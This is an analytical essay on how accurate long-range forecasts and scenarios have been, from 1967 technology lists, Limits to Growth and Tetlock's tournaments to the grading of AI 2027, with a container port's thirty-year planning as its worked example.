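Among the 1967 forecasts, the best grades went to cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. The worst went to human hibernation, missile defence, and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. About 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with no more than 50 per cent in any other field. Albright attributes this to computing's sustained trend of rising capability and falling cost, which let more people experiment. That is probably right, but a planner in 1967 would also have had to guess which trends would last.

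The cut-off produces some odd results. A grade of 3 meant the innovation had not happened yet. If seven judges gave a forecast 2 and one gave it 3, it averaged 2.125 and failed. If four gave it 1 and four gave it 3, it averaged 2 and passed, although half the panel thought it had not happened. Hines graded the list himself and found that 49 per cent had clearly occurred and another 25 per cent were close.

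Kahn and Wiener were too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant something weaker, but points to a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, to which they gave odds equivalent to between 17 and 83 per cent. They must therefore have thought the hundred innovations on the first list were more than 83 per cent likely. Even with near misses included, Hines's count comes to only 74 per cent. It is harder to judge how well they did by the standards of 1967, because nobody asked other experts to assess the same list at the time.

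Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of the American predictions he examined had come true or were coming true, and that specialists did no better than anyone else. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. This matters for scenarios because they are mostly about effects. A port that correctly expects clean fuel still has to work out how it will affect trade.

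### How the scoring rule changes the score

The largest of these checks is Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), which used forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents, most of them published between 1964 and 1990. Mullins counted a forecast as correct if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's length either side of the predicted date. By this rule, Kahn and Wiener got 12 out of 32 right.

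| Method behind the forecast | Forecasts checked | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% |
| Computer or mathematical models | 109 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

The low figure for scenarios is weak evidence against them. More than a third of the scenario forecasts were about the economy, the subject forecasters got wrong most often, with 18 per cent correct. And if any of the statements came from rival scenarios in the same set, they could not all have come true, so a set could include the actual outcome and still have most of its statements marked wrong.

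Mullins also found that accuracy was no lower for longer-range forecasts. Forecasts for ten years ahead succeeded 34 per cent of the time, and those for more than twenty years 36 per cent. But the margin of error allowed grows with the horizon, from three years either way for a ten-year forecast to almost ten years for Kahn and Wiener's. The result suggests that errors in timing grew roughly in proportion to the horizon, not that distant events are as easy to date as near ones. An earlier study of technology forecasts by Fye and colleagues used a similar rule and found a steep fall, from about 38 per cent for horizons of up to ten years to 14 per cent for longer ones. The difference in subjects does not explain the conflict, because 37 per cent of the technology forecasts Mullins assessed succeeded.

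Forecasts score better under a more lenient rule. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, asked ten senior US Army scientists to grade 81 forecasts from the 1990s about 2020, and judged the forecasts' accuracy "quite high". A forecast counted as entirely true if anyone in a technologically developed country had built and tested the system, offered it for sale or used it experimentally. That rule suits an army that wants to know what could be built in a war, but the port needs to know when most ships will burn clean fuel, which may be decades after the first one does.

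Kott and Perconti also describe a rare check of scenarios themselves. In 1981, researchers sorted 18 scenarios about mental health care into nine that they expected to happen by 2011 and nine that they did not. They sorted 13 correctly. Tossing a coin for each scenario would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty, so the result is encouraging but could be luck.

### *The Limits to Growth* against fifty years of data

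*The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report for the Club of Rome, contains a real set of scenarios with numbers attached. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a computer model called World3, in which population, industry, food, resources and pollution affect one another. Population and investment feed their own growth until shortages or pollution, often after a long delay, push them down. The report presented 12 scenarios up to 2100, which its authors said were not predictions. The Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* explains the choice of four for comparison with later data:

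- In "business as usual", historical patterns continue until resources run short and the system collapses.
- "Business as usual 2" starts with twice the resources, and pollution causes the collapse.
- In "comprehensive technology", people cut pollution and raise crop yields and efficiency, which postpones the declines until late in the century.
- In "stabilized world", people also shift from industrial growth to health and education, and the economy levels off.

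Researchers disagree about which *Limits to Growth* scenario best fits the data. Turner found in 2008 and again in 2012 that business as usual did. Gaya Herrington, in *Update to limits to growth* (2021), used a later version of the model and found the closest fits were business as usual 2 and comprehensive technology. Nebel, Kling and colleagues, in *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), put business as usual narrowly ahead of business as usual 2, with total errors of 0.332 and 0.347 on a scale where zero is a perfect fit. The data therefore do not yet show whether the world is closer to business as usual, in which resources run out, or business as usual 2, in which pollution causes the decline.

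Nebel and colleagues then had a computer vary 35 of the model's parameters to fit the data better. The total error fell to 0.272, and the new version showed a collapse between 2024 and 2030. But its error for human welfare was twice as large as in the business-as-usual scenario, and some of the fitted values are hard to believe. For example, the fitting raised the share of working-age people in the labour force from 75 to 102 per cent. A closer fit obtained this way is poor evidence that the model has the causes right.

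The data are also weakest for pollution and resources, the two factors that set off the model's collapses. Nebel and colleagues used carbon dioxide to represent all pollution and fossil fuels to represent all resources. They concede that the model's relationships are valid only while growth continues, and that nobody should rely on its date for the peak. Fifty years of data have therefore tested only the model's projections of growth, not of collapse, much as early emissions data could not show whether the highest climate pathway was right about 2100.

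Warm (2026), a sympathetic amateur, writes in a guest blog post, *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, that the recalibrated run implied an industrial slump by 2025 at the latest, and that none occurred. He then raised the model's initial resources by about a fifth so that industrial output matched car production, which moved the peak later. Car production is a crude proxy for world industrial output, so his new date deserves little weight. But if supporters can refit the model whenever it misses a date, no missed date will count as evidence against it.

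Critics have objected to the model's design since the 1970s. *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) cites a 1976 analysis which found the model so sensitive to some parameters that the researchers had to tune them to get the published results. It adds that the report presented an exploratory model as something more scientific, and that critics then attacked the model as a prediction. Nebel and colleagues reply that every version they tried still overshot and collapsed. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026), a preprint, argues that the scenarios are designed so that every path based on growth ends in collapse. If so, the versions agree more because of the model's design than because of how the world works.

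At least one scenario in the set came close to what happened in the first fifty years, but a simple continuation of 1970 trends, with no collapse, might have done so too. Nebel and colleagues compared the scenarios only with one another. Adding that trend to the comparison would show whether the model has predicted any better so far.

### Experts on borders and bombs

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) draws on a better kind of record, with numerical probabilities written down at the time for a fixed list of countries. The forecasts came from a side project of Tetlock's long study of political experts. In 1988, 13 people estimated how likely each of 21 candidates was to test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same and also judged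 40 possible secessions and border changes. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022.

The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not, so lower is better. The table compares the forecasters with two simple rules: one always predicts no change, and the other gives every country the average rate of change for the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

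| Subject and horizon | Share that changed | No-change rule | Average-rate rule | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
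| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Specialists were better than non-specialists at forecasting which countries would become declared nuclear powers, but they had no advantage in forecasts about borders. Over 25 years, specialists gave the countries that did become declared nuclear powers an average probability of 72 per cent, against 52 per cent from non-specialists. Specialists also raised fewer false alarms, as they were wrong 23 per cent of the time when they put a country above 50 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for non-specialists.

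Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the requirements for building a nuclear bomb are much better understood than the causes of secession. One forecaster reasoned in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but that strong forces deterred most of them, except in South Asia and North Korea, where those forces were too weak. The explanation from Tetlock and colleagues is plausible, but two subjects, nuclear proliferation and secession, are too few to establish it.

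Errors grew with time in both subjects, about two and a half times as fast for borders. Some of that growth was unavoidable because more borders had changed by the end, which the average-rate rule takes into account. The border forecasters' error was about a third lower than the rule's at five and ten years, but only about a tenth lower at 25 years. The nuclear specialists' error was still about half the rule's after 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that border forecasts would become no better than a constant guess of 50 per cent soon after 50 years, but they are extrapolating from only three horizons.

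The nuclear result depends on three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The researchers say they chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5 per cent, and the others put it at 13 per cent. The specialists scored better because there was no war, but would have scored worse if there had been one. Nobody can tell from a single quarter-century which estimate was closer to the true risk.

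### What this means for a thirty-year plan

For a port planning a quay for the next thirty years, a specialist's forecast is worth having where change is slow and its causes are understood, as with sea level. Contrasting scenarios are more useful where the outcome depends on politics, because the border results suggest that a specialist may then be no better than a well-read generalist, and that neither will do much better than assuming the average rate of change. Nobody has tested forecasts of tariffs or carbon rules in this way, so the port would be reasoning by analogy.

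Long-range forecasts are less reliable about when a change will happen than about its direction. About two thirds of Mullins's forecasts for more than twenty years ahead were wrong even with a margin of six years or more either way. Waiting for a signpost, an event that shows the change is under way, is therefore safer than relying on the forecast date.

Small risks also add up faster than people expect. If a rival port has a constant 10 per cent chance of opening in each five-year period, it has a 47 per cent chance of opening within thirty years. Most of Tetlock's forecasters who started at 10 per cent or more raised their later estimates by less than this arithmetic requires. A board could therefore dismiss a scenario as remote when it has an almost even chance of happening.

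This evidence comes from a small and possibly unrepresentative sample. Researchers check famous books and clearly worded forecasts. Mullins could verify only 435 of 761 usable forecasts, and just one, which was wrong, came from an edition of *Global Trends*. One of Kott and Perconti's five sources was a 1991 novel whose accuracy they call "uncanny", and a wildly wrong novel would have been easier to forget. Muehlhauser (2019) concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that we can learn little from past exercises because so many forecasts were too vague to judge. Vague wording also lets graders who know the outcome interpret a forecast to match it.

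The port could leave later planners a better record with little extra work. It would state the range of traffic that counts as a match for each scenario, include one simple forecast based on the past trend alongside the full set, and name someone outside the planning team to grade the scenarios and the forecast every ten years.

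## Do scenarios or probabilistic forecasts lead to better judgments, and can they be combined?

Which method works better depends on what people have to judge. In one large experiment, scenario training made volunteers' forecasts of the next few months more accurate than no training did, but probability training improved them more. In another experiment, people who saw scenarios chose strategies that worked in a wide range of futures more often than people who saw forecasts. Planners can combine the methods by writing scenarios and then forecasting early signs of each, but nobody seems to have tested whether this improves decisions.

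### How a forecasting tournament works

In a forecasting tournament, competitors give probabilities for the same events, and the organisers score them by the same rule. The best-known tournament ran from 2011 to 2015. IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, asked five university teams for probabilities on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012.

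The tournament used the original Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for every possible answer. It runs from 0 (perfect) to 2, and for a yes-or-no question it is twice the score given by the version used for the long-range forecasts of borders and nuclear weapons.

Suppose a forecaster at the container port has 100 days to predict whether a shipping line will open a new service by the end of the year. She says 60 per cent for the first 50 days, hears some encouraging news, and says 90 per cent for the last 50. If the service opens, her score is (0.6 − 1)² + (0.4 − 0)², or 0.32, on each of the early days and 0.02 on each of the later ones, an average of 0.17. If it does not open, the daily scores are 0.72 and 1.62, an average of 1.17. A forecaster who said 50 per cent throughout would score 0.5 either way.

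The scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70 per cent and says so can expect a score of 0.42. If she exaggerates to 90 per cent, she can expect a worse score of 0.50.

The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the forecasting tournament. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that 86 per cent of the time, the project's best method of combining forecasts gave a probability on the right side of 50 per cent. The method beat the simple average of untrained volunteers working alone by 60 per cent. But AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable probability would be between 10 and 90 per cent. This excluded the remote possibilities that scenario planners often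 most want to discuss.

### Forty-five minutes of training

The project also ran experiments on its own volunteers. In the first year, it randomly assigned 1,593 people to scenario training, probability training or no training (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Each course took about 45 minutes.

Scenario training taught people to think of new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. It also taught them not to predict too much change, write incoherent scenarios, or give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that total more than 100 per cent. Probability training taught them to ask how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates, extend trends, and watch for overconfidence.

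Over the 85 questions that closed that year, people with scenario training were more accurate than people with no training, and people with probability training were more accurate than both groups. If the two kinds of training were equally effective, a gap at least as large as the one between them would occur by chance about 26 times in 1,000 (*p* = .026).

For questions open at least a month, the researchers also published average scores for different stages of the forecasting period. They reported separate scores for people who worked alone, people who worked alone but could see the crowd's forecasts, and people in teams. The table gives the simple average of the three groups' scores. Lower scores are better.

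| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Scenario training helped mainly in the first week, when the outcome was furthest away and people knew least. Supporters of scenarios could see this as a hint that the training would help more over longer periods, but the evidence is weak because the differences are small, the researchers did not report a separate test of this pattern, and volunteers chose which questions to answer.

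Questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and none for more than 418, so the experiment provides good evidence about forecasts for the next few months but very little about plans for the next few decades. The main advice in probability training, to look up how often similar events have happened, works well for elections and border clashes. A port director trying to anticipate the next twenty years of carbon rules can find few similar cases, so the advantage of probability training might shrink over that horizon. It might also persist, since overconfidence is a problem over any period.

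The scenario course also differed greatly from a scenario workshop, since it did not involve interviewing decision-makers, building a matrix or testing a strategy. It taught people to avoid giving probabilities that add up to more than 100%, an error Tetlock had found in his earlier scenario exercises with political experts. This may be why the course improved forecasts, while those exercises had distorted them.

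Working in teams made more difference than either course. In the last week of a question, untrained people in teams scored 0.22, against 0.31 for untrained people working alone. The project dropped the separate scenario course after the first year but kept part of it in later training. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, describe a single module that taught forecasters to look for similar past events and to imagine possible futures.

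### Choosing how much fish to catch

The Good Judgment experiment measured accuracy, but planners mostly want to make better choices. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, the study led by RAND researchers, participants recommended a policy for an imaginary fishery. They had to balance income against the health of the fish stock, while scientists disagreed about how much fishing it could sustain.

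Maven's Notebook's *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (2023) reports researcher Andrew Parker's account of the experiment, which he helped conduct. Participants used a computer dashboard to explore many futures freely before building a policy from 79 possible combinations. The researchers had identified 18 of these as having a relatively high expected value, and five of the 18 were also robust. They randomly assigned each participant a dashboard organised around either scenarios or forecasts, and only the forecast version gave probabilities.

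The two groups explored the options in much the same way, and equal numbers found a policy with a high expected value. But the scenario group chose one of the five robust policies significantly more often. The researchers attribute this largely to that group's attention to the worst futures. Having probabilities did not seem to help the forecast group, whose members were more likely to agree that they had pictured a single future and planned for it.

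This is the best direct evidence that scenarios can improve a choice, because the scenario group became more cautious without becoming less likely to find a policy that did well on average. But 18 policies counted as having "relatively high" expected value, and the robust five may have had lower expected values than some of the others. Whether the extra caution was worthwhile depends on how likely the bad futures were. If the probabilities in the forecast version were sound, people who concentrated on the worst cases may have given up too much expected value to protect against them.

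The researchers originally planned to test their expectation that scenarios would help people discover an adaptive strategy that was not among the options they first saw. Both groups explored in similar ways, so the results give little support to the idea that scenarios make people more inventive. The dashboard also supplied the futures, which real planners have to think of themselves.

*The Forecast Trap* (2022), also about fisheries, argues that the model that forecasts best can lead managers to worse decisions, which is another reason to measure choices as well as accuracy. It suggests that managers also try actions that none of the available forecasts recommends. A traffic model at the port could be nearly right in every ordinary year but useless for deciding whether to build new berths if it is wrong about the one collapse in traffic that would make them a mistake.

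### Turning scenarios into questions

In a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article, J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock made the best-known proposal for combining the two methods. They thought scenarios gave "too panoramic a view" to act on, while forecasts gave "too narrow a glimpse". They suggested writing several scenarios, deriving a cluster of short-term questions from each, having good forecasters answer them, and revising the scenarios as the answers come in.

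Each question has to be precise enough for a clairvoyant to answer without asking what it means. For example, "Will the rival port become a threat?" is too vague, but it could be replaced with "Will the rival port handle more than a million containers in 2028?"

A cluster resembles a list of signposts, but forecasts can give an earlier warning, because a probability can rise from 10 to 20 per cent before anything visible happens. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) illustrates this with the pandemic. If forecasters in late 2020 doubted that an effective vaccine would be available by the following spring, governments and companies could start planning for a long disruption before then.

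Scoblic and Tetlock's own example used four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, ranging from "Triumphant" to "Imploding". For the triumphant scenario, they suggested asking whether China's economy would grow by more than 10 per cent in 2023. It grew by about 5 per cent, but planners learn almost nothing from that answer, because growth above 10 per cent was very unlikely even in a world where China eventually triumphed. The answer would probably have been no in all four scenarios. A useful question, like a good signpost, has to distinguish one scenario from the others, and its answer has to be uncertain.

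### A worked cluster

Suppose the port's planners write a scenario in which a rival across the border takes most of the traffic within twenty years, and initially give it a 10 per cent chance. They choose three yes-or-no questions whose answers will be known by the end of 2028. For each question, they estimate how likely a "yes" is if the rival is going to succeed, and how likely it is if the rival is not.

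| Question | Chance of "yes" if the rival succeeds | Chance of "yes" if it does not | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the neighbouring government sign a contract to deepen the rival's channel to 16 metres? | 60% | 15% | Yes |
| Will any of the port's three largest customers open a weekly service to the rival? | 50% | 20% | No |
| Will the port handle fewer containers in 2028 than in 2027? | 40% | 30% | Yes |

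Bayes' rule gives the new probability. A 10 per cent chance is the same as odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. For each answer, the planners multiply the odds by the chance of that answer if the rival succeeds, divided by its chance if the rival does not:

- The contract multiplies the odds by 60/15, or 4, which gives 0.444.
- The missing service multiplies them by 50/80, which gives 0.278.
- The fall in traffic multiplies them by 40/30, which gives 0.370.

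Odds of 0.370 are a probability of 27 per cent. With the payoffs used earlier, staging the expansion is better than waiting only while the rival's chance is below about 19 per cent. This assumes that high and low trade are equally likely if the rival fails, and that carbon rules are equally likely to be strict or lax. The increase would therefore change the board's decision from staging to waiting.

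Forecasts could have warned the board sooner. By the planners' figures, a signed contract alone would raise the rival's chance of success to 31 per cent, and a firm "no" would lower it to 5 per cent. If forecasters put the chance of a contract at 70 per cent early in 2028, the rival's chance is already 0.7 × 31 + 0.3 × 5, or about 23 per cent. This assumes that the forecasters' evidence is relevant to the rival's success only because it bears on whether the contract will be signed.

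The planners can use the same arithmetic to work out which questions are worth asking. A fall in traffic would by itself raise the rival's chance only from 10 to 13 per cent, too little to change the decision. They should replace the question about traffic with one whose answer could change it.

The calculation also treats each answer as separate evidence. Three "yes" answers would have put the rival's chance at 60 per cent. But if customers automatically open a service once the channel is deep enough, the second "yes" adds nothing to the first, and the right figure is 37 per cent. Planners can easily count the same evidence twice in this way, and a long list of related questions will make them overconfident.

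The numbers in the two middle columns are the weakest. Forecasters will know by the end of 2028 whether they were right about the contract, but nobody will know before the 2040s whether the contract was four times as likely in a world where the rival succeeds.

### Conditional forecasts and poor stand-ins

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. The port could ask forecasters how likely its traffic is to fall by 5 per cent by 2030 if the neighbouring government signs the contract, and how likely if it does not. If they answer 40 per cent and 15 per cent, the contract is worth watching because the two probabilities are so far apart.

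Only one of the two forecasts can be scored, because the contract will either be signed or not. The gap between them also doesn't mean that the contract would cause the fall. The neighbouring government may sign because shipping lines have already told it they plan to move, in which case the port would gain little by lobbying against the contract.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, concede that tournaments are badly suited to extreme long-run risks, because feedback is slow and good short-term stand-ins are hard to find. A question from the 2011 tournament illustrates the second problem. Forecasters were asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year, and the best of them started at about 20 per cent and went lower. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman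 caught fishing illegally stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death.

The organisers counted the killing as a "yes". Trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. A planner using this question as an early sign of war between states would have raised the alarm over an arrest at sea. A question worded precisely enough to score may no longer measure what the planner wanted to know.

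### Has anybody tested the combination?

*Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, 2026) sets out a procedure for governments to combine scenarios with forecasts. Planners agree on the topic and write scenarios in the usual way. They break each scenario into driving forces and then into observable signals, turn the signals into scorable questions, and keep the most informative ones. Forecasters answer these, and the planners use the probabilities and the reasons behind them to revise the scenarios. If an answer surprises the planners, they re-examine their assumptions. They then brief policymakers, ideally when a budget or plan is due, and repeat the process.

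The procedure is sensible and addresses a common failure of scenario projects, which is that nobody watches the signposts afterwards. Its designers call it exploratory, and they describe how to do it but report no trial against scenarios alone or forecasts alone. RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* likewise explains how analysts could fit forecasts into methods they already use, including scenario planning. The Good Judgment Project's later module comes closest to a tested combination, but it taught people to forecast and did not ask them to choose a strategy.

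Policymakers may also ignore scenarios that are combined with forecasts. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* cites a study that found policymakers essentially ignored the forecasts from an American intelligence tournament and a similar project. Those forecasters had the accuracy that scenario planners lack and were still ignored, so adding probabilities to scenarios may not make managers pay attention to them.

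### *AI 2027*: a story with dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) combines story and forecast differently. It describes month by month how companies might automate AI research and what could follow. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached the end. They then discarded the draft and did it all again. They drew on extrapolated trends, war games and comments from experts. After finishing a "race" ending, they added a more hopeful "slowdown" ending that branches from roughly the same premises.

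They call the result a scenario, but their stated goal was "predictive accuracy", which makes it a forecast by the usual definition. It has two endings but gives only one account of the years before them. A team following Scoblic and Tetlock would have written several accounts and asked which one the world was entering.

A story also has to give each event a date. AI 2027 puts human-level AI in 2027 because its writers thought that was the most likely single year. Their median estimates were somewhat later, meaning they thought it would probably arrive after 2027, and in November 2025 they added a note to say so. A table of probabilities would have kept readers from misunderstanding the date, but far fewer people would have read it.

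The main advantage of this approach is that others can check it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", could pass for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years. A co-author of *AI 2027* wrote that praise, but anyone can read the earlier scenario and judge it for themselves.

The story states its events as facts, without probabilities, so it cannot have a Brier score. AI Futures Project, which wrote the story, instead compared the pace of actual progress with the pace it had predicted. Its *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, and in July 2026 the group raised the figure to about 75 per cent. It judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. At 65 per cent, an event that the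 story put in December 2027, 32 months after publication, would happen about 49 months after publication, in spring 2029. At 75 per cent, it would happen in late 2028.

A single figure for pace leaves out important detail. Some of the dispute concerns "uplift", or how much AI speeds up programmers' work, for which the grade was only 17 per cent. The AI Futures Project says it initially overestimated uplift. A later study by the evaluation group METR found that AI tools had been slowing experienced programmers down. The project now thinks uplift in late 2025 was roughly at the level it had originally estimated for early 2025, so the grade is arguably too harsh.

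The port could run into the same problem. Suppose it believes it handled 2 million containers this year and forecasts 2.2 million for next year. It then handles 2.1 million, and a recount shows that the first year's total was really 1.9 million. Traffic grew by 200,000, as forecast, but it appears to have grown by only 100,000 when measured from the mistaken total.

Averages can also mislead in the other direction. In an exchange on Second Thoughts, a newsletter that reviewed the scenario critically, the reviewer said that leading AI companies' revenue was 80 per cent of the predicted figure. One of the scenario's writers replied that the 80 per cent averaged the grades for revenue and company valuations, and that revenue itself was ahead of the prediction. These disputes would be easier to settle if the writers had fixed the scoring rule and named an outside grader when they published the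 scenario.

The writers have kept their forecasts separate from the story and have revised them in both directions. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) uses a milestone called the automated coder, the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median date for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, partly because the length of task AI could complete seemed to be doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. In November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

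*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, but most forecasters underestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts. He found that superforecasters, the people with the best records in tournaments like IARPA's, had underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

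This is a warning for anyone who plans to give scenarios to a panel of proven forecasters. Their record comes mostly from politics, where it is often right to assume that things will continue much as before. Forecasters who assume this will tend to predict developments too late when a trend is accelerating. But one field over 18 months is a small sample, and *AI 2027* is one famous scenario among many that nobody has graded.

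The grades also cover only the story's opening, and its first year mostly extended existing trends. The two endings depend on what happens after AI takes over most AI research. As with the early decades of *The Limits to Growth*, a good match so far is only weak evidence that the dramatic later events will happen.

### Which method to use, and when

| | Scenarios | Tournament forecasts | Question clusters |
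|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Usually years to decades | Usually under a year | Signs over the next year or two of changes that take decades |
| Feedback | Late, and on one outcome | Within months, on many questions | Within months or years on the signs, but late on what they mean |
| Cost | Planners' weeks and managers' days | Many forecasters who keep updating | Both, plus someone to write and maintain the questions |
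| Naming events in advance | A rough description is enough | Every event needs an exact definition | The signs need exact definitions, the scenarios do not |

Forecasts are the better tool for predicting the port's traffic next year, because the port can define the question exactly and score the answers soon. Scenarios are better for deciding which threats to the new berths deserve attention. A cluster is worth the extra effort when the board can still change course, as with a staged expansion. If the board has already signed for the large expansion, it would mostly use an early warning to learn of its mistake sooner.

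The cost of forecasting depends on its scale. Paying all 1,593 volunteers in the training experiment $150 each would have cost about $240,000 for the year, not counting staff. Ten port employees who each spent an hour a month on a few questions would use about 15 working days a year in total. They would probably be less accurate than a large crowd, but the port could learn from their scores whose forecasts to rely on.

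Derbyshire and colleagues, in their paper on experiments, argue that people can properly assign probabilities only when they can list every possible outcome, which is easier over short periods. This rule is stricter than necessary, because a forecaster can always give some probability to "something else", and the port's threshold for waiting would still apply. But she cannot say what to do about "something else", and she has little evidence for deciding whether its probability should be 5 per cent or 30.

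People are also bad at noticing which events will matter. Axios points out that no journalist wrote about the 2012 paper on CRISPR, the gene-editing method that won a Nobel Prize eight years later. Neither a scenario team nor a panel of forecasters would have asked about it unless somebody had seen its importance. The port can protect itself a little by adding a question that names no cause, such as whether its traffic will fall by a tenth within two years. If the forecasters start to raise their probability and none of the scenarios explains why, the scenario team has probably left something out.
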